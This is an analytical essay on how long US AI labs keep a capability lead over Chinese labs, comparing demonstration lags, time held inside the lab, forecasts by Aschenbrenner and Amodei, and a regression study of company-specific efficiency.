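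| On sale | Claude Opus 4.6, hacking | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
| On sale | GPT-5.5, building exploits | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
| Restricted | Olympiad gold | 4.3 | At most 3.9 | – |
| Restricted | Mythos Preview, building exploits | 4.2 | Negative | 4.2 |
| Restricted | Mythos Preview, hacking overall | Over 7 | – | Over 7 |
| Restricted | Best US models in the July 2026 hacking test | Over 3.5 | Over 3.5 | Over 3.5 |

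The median demonstration lag is 3.8 months for the 27 products on sale that have one, taking the middle of each range and treating upper limits as exact. The two restricted capabilities that Chinese labs have matched took about as long, at 4.2 and 4.3 months. But counting only capabilities that have already been matched may understate how effective restriction is. Chinese labs have gone more than seven months without matching Mythos Preview's overall hacking ability, which is already longer than all but two of the 27 lags for products on sale.

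The published group varies even more. Chinese labs took up to two years to match GPT-3, whose method was in a public paper, but only about ten weeks to show a model similar to Sora. Publication evidently doesn't guarantee a quick match. GPT-3 needed more computing power than most labs had in 2020, and Chinese labs had little to build on.

The lag seems to depend more on how broad the test is than on how much the US lab withheld. On Epoch AI's general index, Chinese labs have matched some of the US models released since the start of 2025, and doing so took four to nine months. On single skills, such as terminal work or front-end coding, they often took one to five months. Mythos Preview follows the same pattern, with a lag of about four months on one skill and more than seven months on hacking as a whole.

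Chinese labs didn't always need access to a US product to match it. In four cases, a Chinese lab showed a comparable capability before the public could use the US system. Matching it took one month for Gemini 1.5 Pro's context length, 2.5 months for Sora, 4.2 for Mythos Preview's exploits and 4.3 for olympiad gold. The evidence for the first two matches is largely the Chinese developers' own claims, and Z.ai may have copied other US models to match Mythos Preview.

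There are too few cases to estimate how much secrecy adds to a lead on average, though they do show that it doesn't always produce a long one. If a third restricted case took a year to match, the average for that group would rise from 4.3 months to 6.8. The rows also aren't independent, since Kimi K3 is the Chinese match in several of them. And labs choose what to restrict. If they restrict their most advanced capabilities, those would take longer to match even if the labs sold them openly.

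### Time inside the lab

All these lags start when a US lab first shows its work, but the lab has known about the capability for longer than that. The life of the secret is

total life = time inside the lab + lag after the first showing

| Capability | Inside the lab | First showing to Chinese match | Total | Basis for the start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 | 14 | About 21 | End of pretraining |
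| o1, mathematics | About 10 | 4.3 | About 14 | Press reports |
| o1, general ability | About 10 | 8.5–10.4 | 18–20 | Press reports |
| Mythos Preview, building exploits | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 | Company documentation |
| Mythos Preview, hacking overall | 1.4 | Over 7 | Over 8 | Company documentation |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The date for o1 is the least certain. In November 2023, the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which Buck treats as an early form of o1. OpenAI held the finished method for less than ten months if Q* was only a related experiment, and for more than ten months if the work began well before the reports. The reports may also have revealed part of the method, because a rival who believed them had a hint ten months before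 the launch.

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, DeepSeek tied o1 after 8.5 months and Alibaba passed it after 10.4 months. Both figures are longer than the lags for o1's score because they count from o1's announcement in September rather than its release in December.

DeepSeek released its first reasoning preview 2.3 months after o1-preview, but its lag looks longer if measured from when OpenAI first had the method internally. If OpenAI had it in November 2023, and DeepSeek got its own version working only shortly before its preview, DeepSeek developed the method about a year after OpenAI.

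Mythos Preview spent much less time inside its lab. According to scaling01, staff got access on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement. The true figure is shorter if they first used an earlier version. Buck thinks competition has cut holding times in general, because a company can no longer risk holding back a leading model for seven months. He expects the trend to reverse if AI systems speed up one company's research so much that it pulls clearly ahead.

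Labs that are catching up also sometimes withhold their results, which makes them look further behind than they are. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Based on public announcements, DeepMind appeared to be 18 months behind OpenAI. The first equally good model with open weights, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published its method.

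### How much secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner claims the largest benefit from secrecy. He estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient every year (half an order of magnitude). If American labs can keep their improvements to themselves, he expects them to gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, which is a lead of two to four years at that rate of progress.

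The observed lags are much shorter. At the same rate, the lags of four to nine months on Epoch AI's index correspond to a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. But this doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because his forecast depended on better security, and he predicted short lags if security didn't improve. He expected American labs to leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and called leaks the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

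He also forecast that the gaps between labs, between countries, and between open and closed models would widen once the leading labs stopped publishing, but this prediction has held up less well. US labs have disclosed little about their best models since GPT-4, yet the lag on Epoch AI's index fell from 14 months to between four and nine. Leaks could also explain the shorter lag. For reasoning models, though, DeepSeek published its algorithm and failed experiments, which suggests that it did much of the work itself.

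Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result from less computing power. Most of these improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by about 10. He expected US companies to match DeepSeek's efficiency without copying it, because they were all making similar progress. He thought access to chips would decide who led.

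Amodei thought that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, and that this was possible only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new. At that stage, raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any lab with a strong base model could afford to catch up. He predicted that this would soon change as companies spent more. As he expected, Chinese labs took somewhat longer to match o3 than o1, but the two ranges overlap.

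Amodei estimated that DeepSeek-V3 was close to US models seven to ten months older. He counted from when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from its release, so his estimate is closer to a knowledge lag than most published figures. But he is a competitor of DeepSeek, and he gave the estimate in an essay arguing for tighter chip controls. He wanted the controls to keep China from getting millions of chips, so that only the US and its allies would have the most powerful models in 2026–27, at least for a time. The US lead had not grown by July 2026, when the gap on Epoch AI's index was the same as in August 2025.

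Other researchers think that ideas spread within months. Epoch AI says they spread through gossip between researchers, staff changing employers, and labs reconstructing methods from public information. Buck estimates that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the company staff he asked gave similar answers. In Fast Company Middle East, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, puts open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones.

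These figures fit the demonstration lags better than a lead of years does. But Buck was estimating how useful inside information is to a well-connected American safety researcher, which is weak evidence of how quickly a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou learns a method. Longpre's figure covers finished models, so it also reflects chips and copying. RAND's report gives no single figure. Some methods lose their value in weeks, and others may stay valuable for years.

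Epoch AI also points out that learning a method isn't enough to catch up. A lab that understood a rival's model on release day would still have to train its own, which might take three months. Twelve of the 27 demonstration lags for products on sale are shorter than that. In those cases, the Chinese lab had probably started before the US release or needed only a short final stage of training.

### A statistical estimate

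Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the effect of secret methods without trying to identify them. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For a model with score *y* and training computation *c*, they fitted

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(*c*) + period + company + remainder

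The period term captures progress shared across the field, while the company term captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than expected from its computing power. Dividing a term by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of computing power. DeepSeek's company term is 0.282, so its advantage over small developers is equivalent to having 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3, times as much computing power.

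The same calculation gives about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and 10 for OpenAI. OpenAI's methods were therefore worth about 1.5 times as much computing power as Qwen's and 4.6 times as much as DeepSeek's. Both ratios are well below Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100. They are also very uncertain, since OpenAI's term isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

At the frontier, computing power mattered much more than secret methods. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the left side of the formula rose by 2.5. Extra computing power would have raised it by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7, and the difference between the two companies by 0.3. The remainder, which was specific to the two models, lowered it by 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to computing power.

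They nevertheless conclude that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume, because some companies were consistently more efficient than others. The evidence is indirect because the study measures the size of each company's advantage, not how long it lasted. The company term also includes the effects of good data and training on a stronger model's answers, which aren't secret methods. The data also leave out reasoning models, where Aschenbrenner expected the most valuable secrets.

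### Other explanations for the lags

Computing power could account for the whole average lag. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year, while training computation grows about 5 times. Together, these improve frontier models each year as much as 15 times more computing power would. At that rate, Chinese labs' average lag of seven months is equivalent to having about 5 times less computing power (15^(7/12)). Epoch AI says many Chinese labs have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. With equal methods, that shortage alone would put them ten months behind.

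On these figures, Chinese labs did better than expected given their chips, so they must have gained something from their own inventions, from copying or from both. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests partly on comparing Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba and ByteDance may be better supplied than those two. US secrecy may still have slowed Chinese labs, but it isn't needed to explain the average lag.

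Data probably matters most in video, and how easily answers can be checked probably matters most in reasoning and coding. R1's weakness in software engineering showed that a method can work well in mathematics and still be hard to apply to tasks whose answers take longer to check.

Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a rival's answers, makes secret methods look less valuable than they are, because the lab can match the rival's scores without learning how the rival achieved them. Buck concedes that the gap between open and closed models therefore understates how far behind the open models' algorithms are. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that several other factors were at least as important as distillation, including innovation by Chinese researchers and the use of hacking and insiders to obtain US methods.

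Theft is especially hard to allow for. Aschenbrenner describes a US indictment alleging that a Google employee copied AI code by pasting it into a notes app and exporting the notes as PDFs. He was caught only after he drew attention by launching start-ups in China. None of the lags in the table are corrected for undetected thefts.

Keeping a method secret would have gained a lab little if another lab was already close to discovering it independently. Moonshot and DeepSeek released similar reasoning models on the same day, which suggests that several labs were close. OpenAI may have underestimated its own lead, since Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

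### Secrets that held

The table contains only capabilities that a US lab announced, so it leaves out the cases in which secrecy worked best. For example, a technique that makes training cheaper may never appear in a product description, and competitors would see only a slightly better or cheaper model.

Aschenbrenner's main example comes from the Second World War. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements. The following year, the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. German scientists had no published result to check his against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. Fermi kept secret the fact that graphite worked at all, whereas AI companies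 reveal that a capability is possible when they announce a product.

His other example is trading firms, some of which keep strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. These firms have a better chance of doing so because they don't sell access to their strategies. A lab that used its best model only for its own research would be in a similar position.

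AI labs have kept at least one important result to themselves for a time. Buck says that OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws when Google DeepMind, which had also found them, published them in 2022. The laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data.
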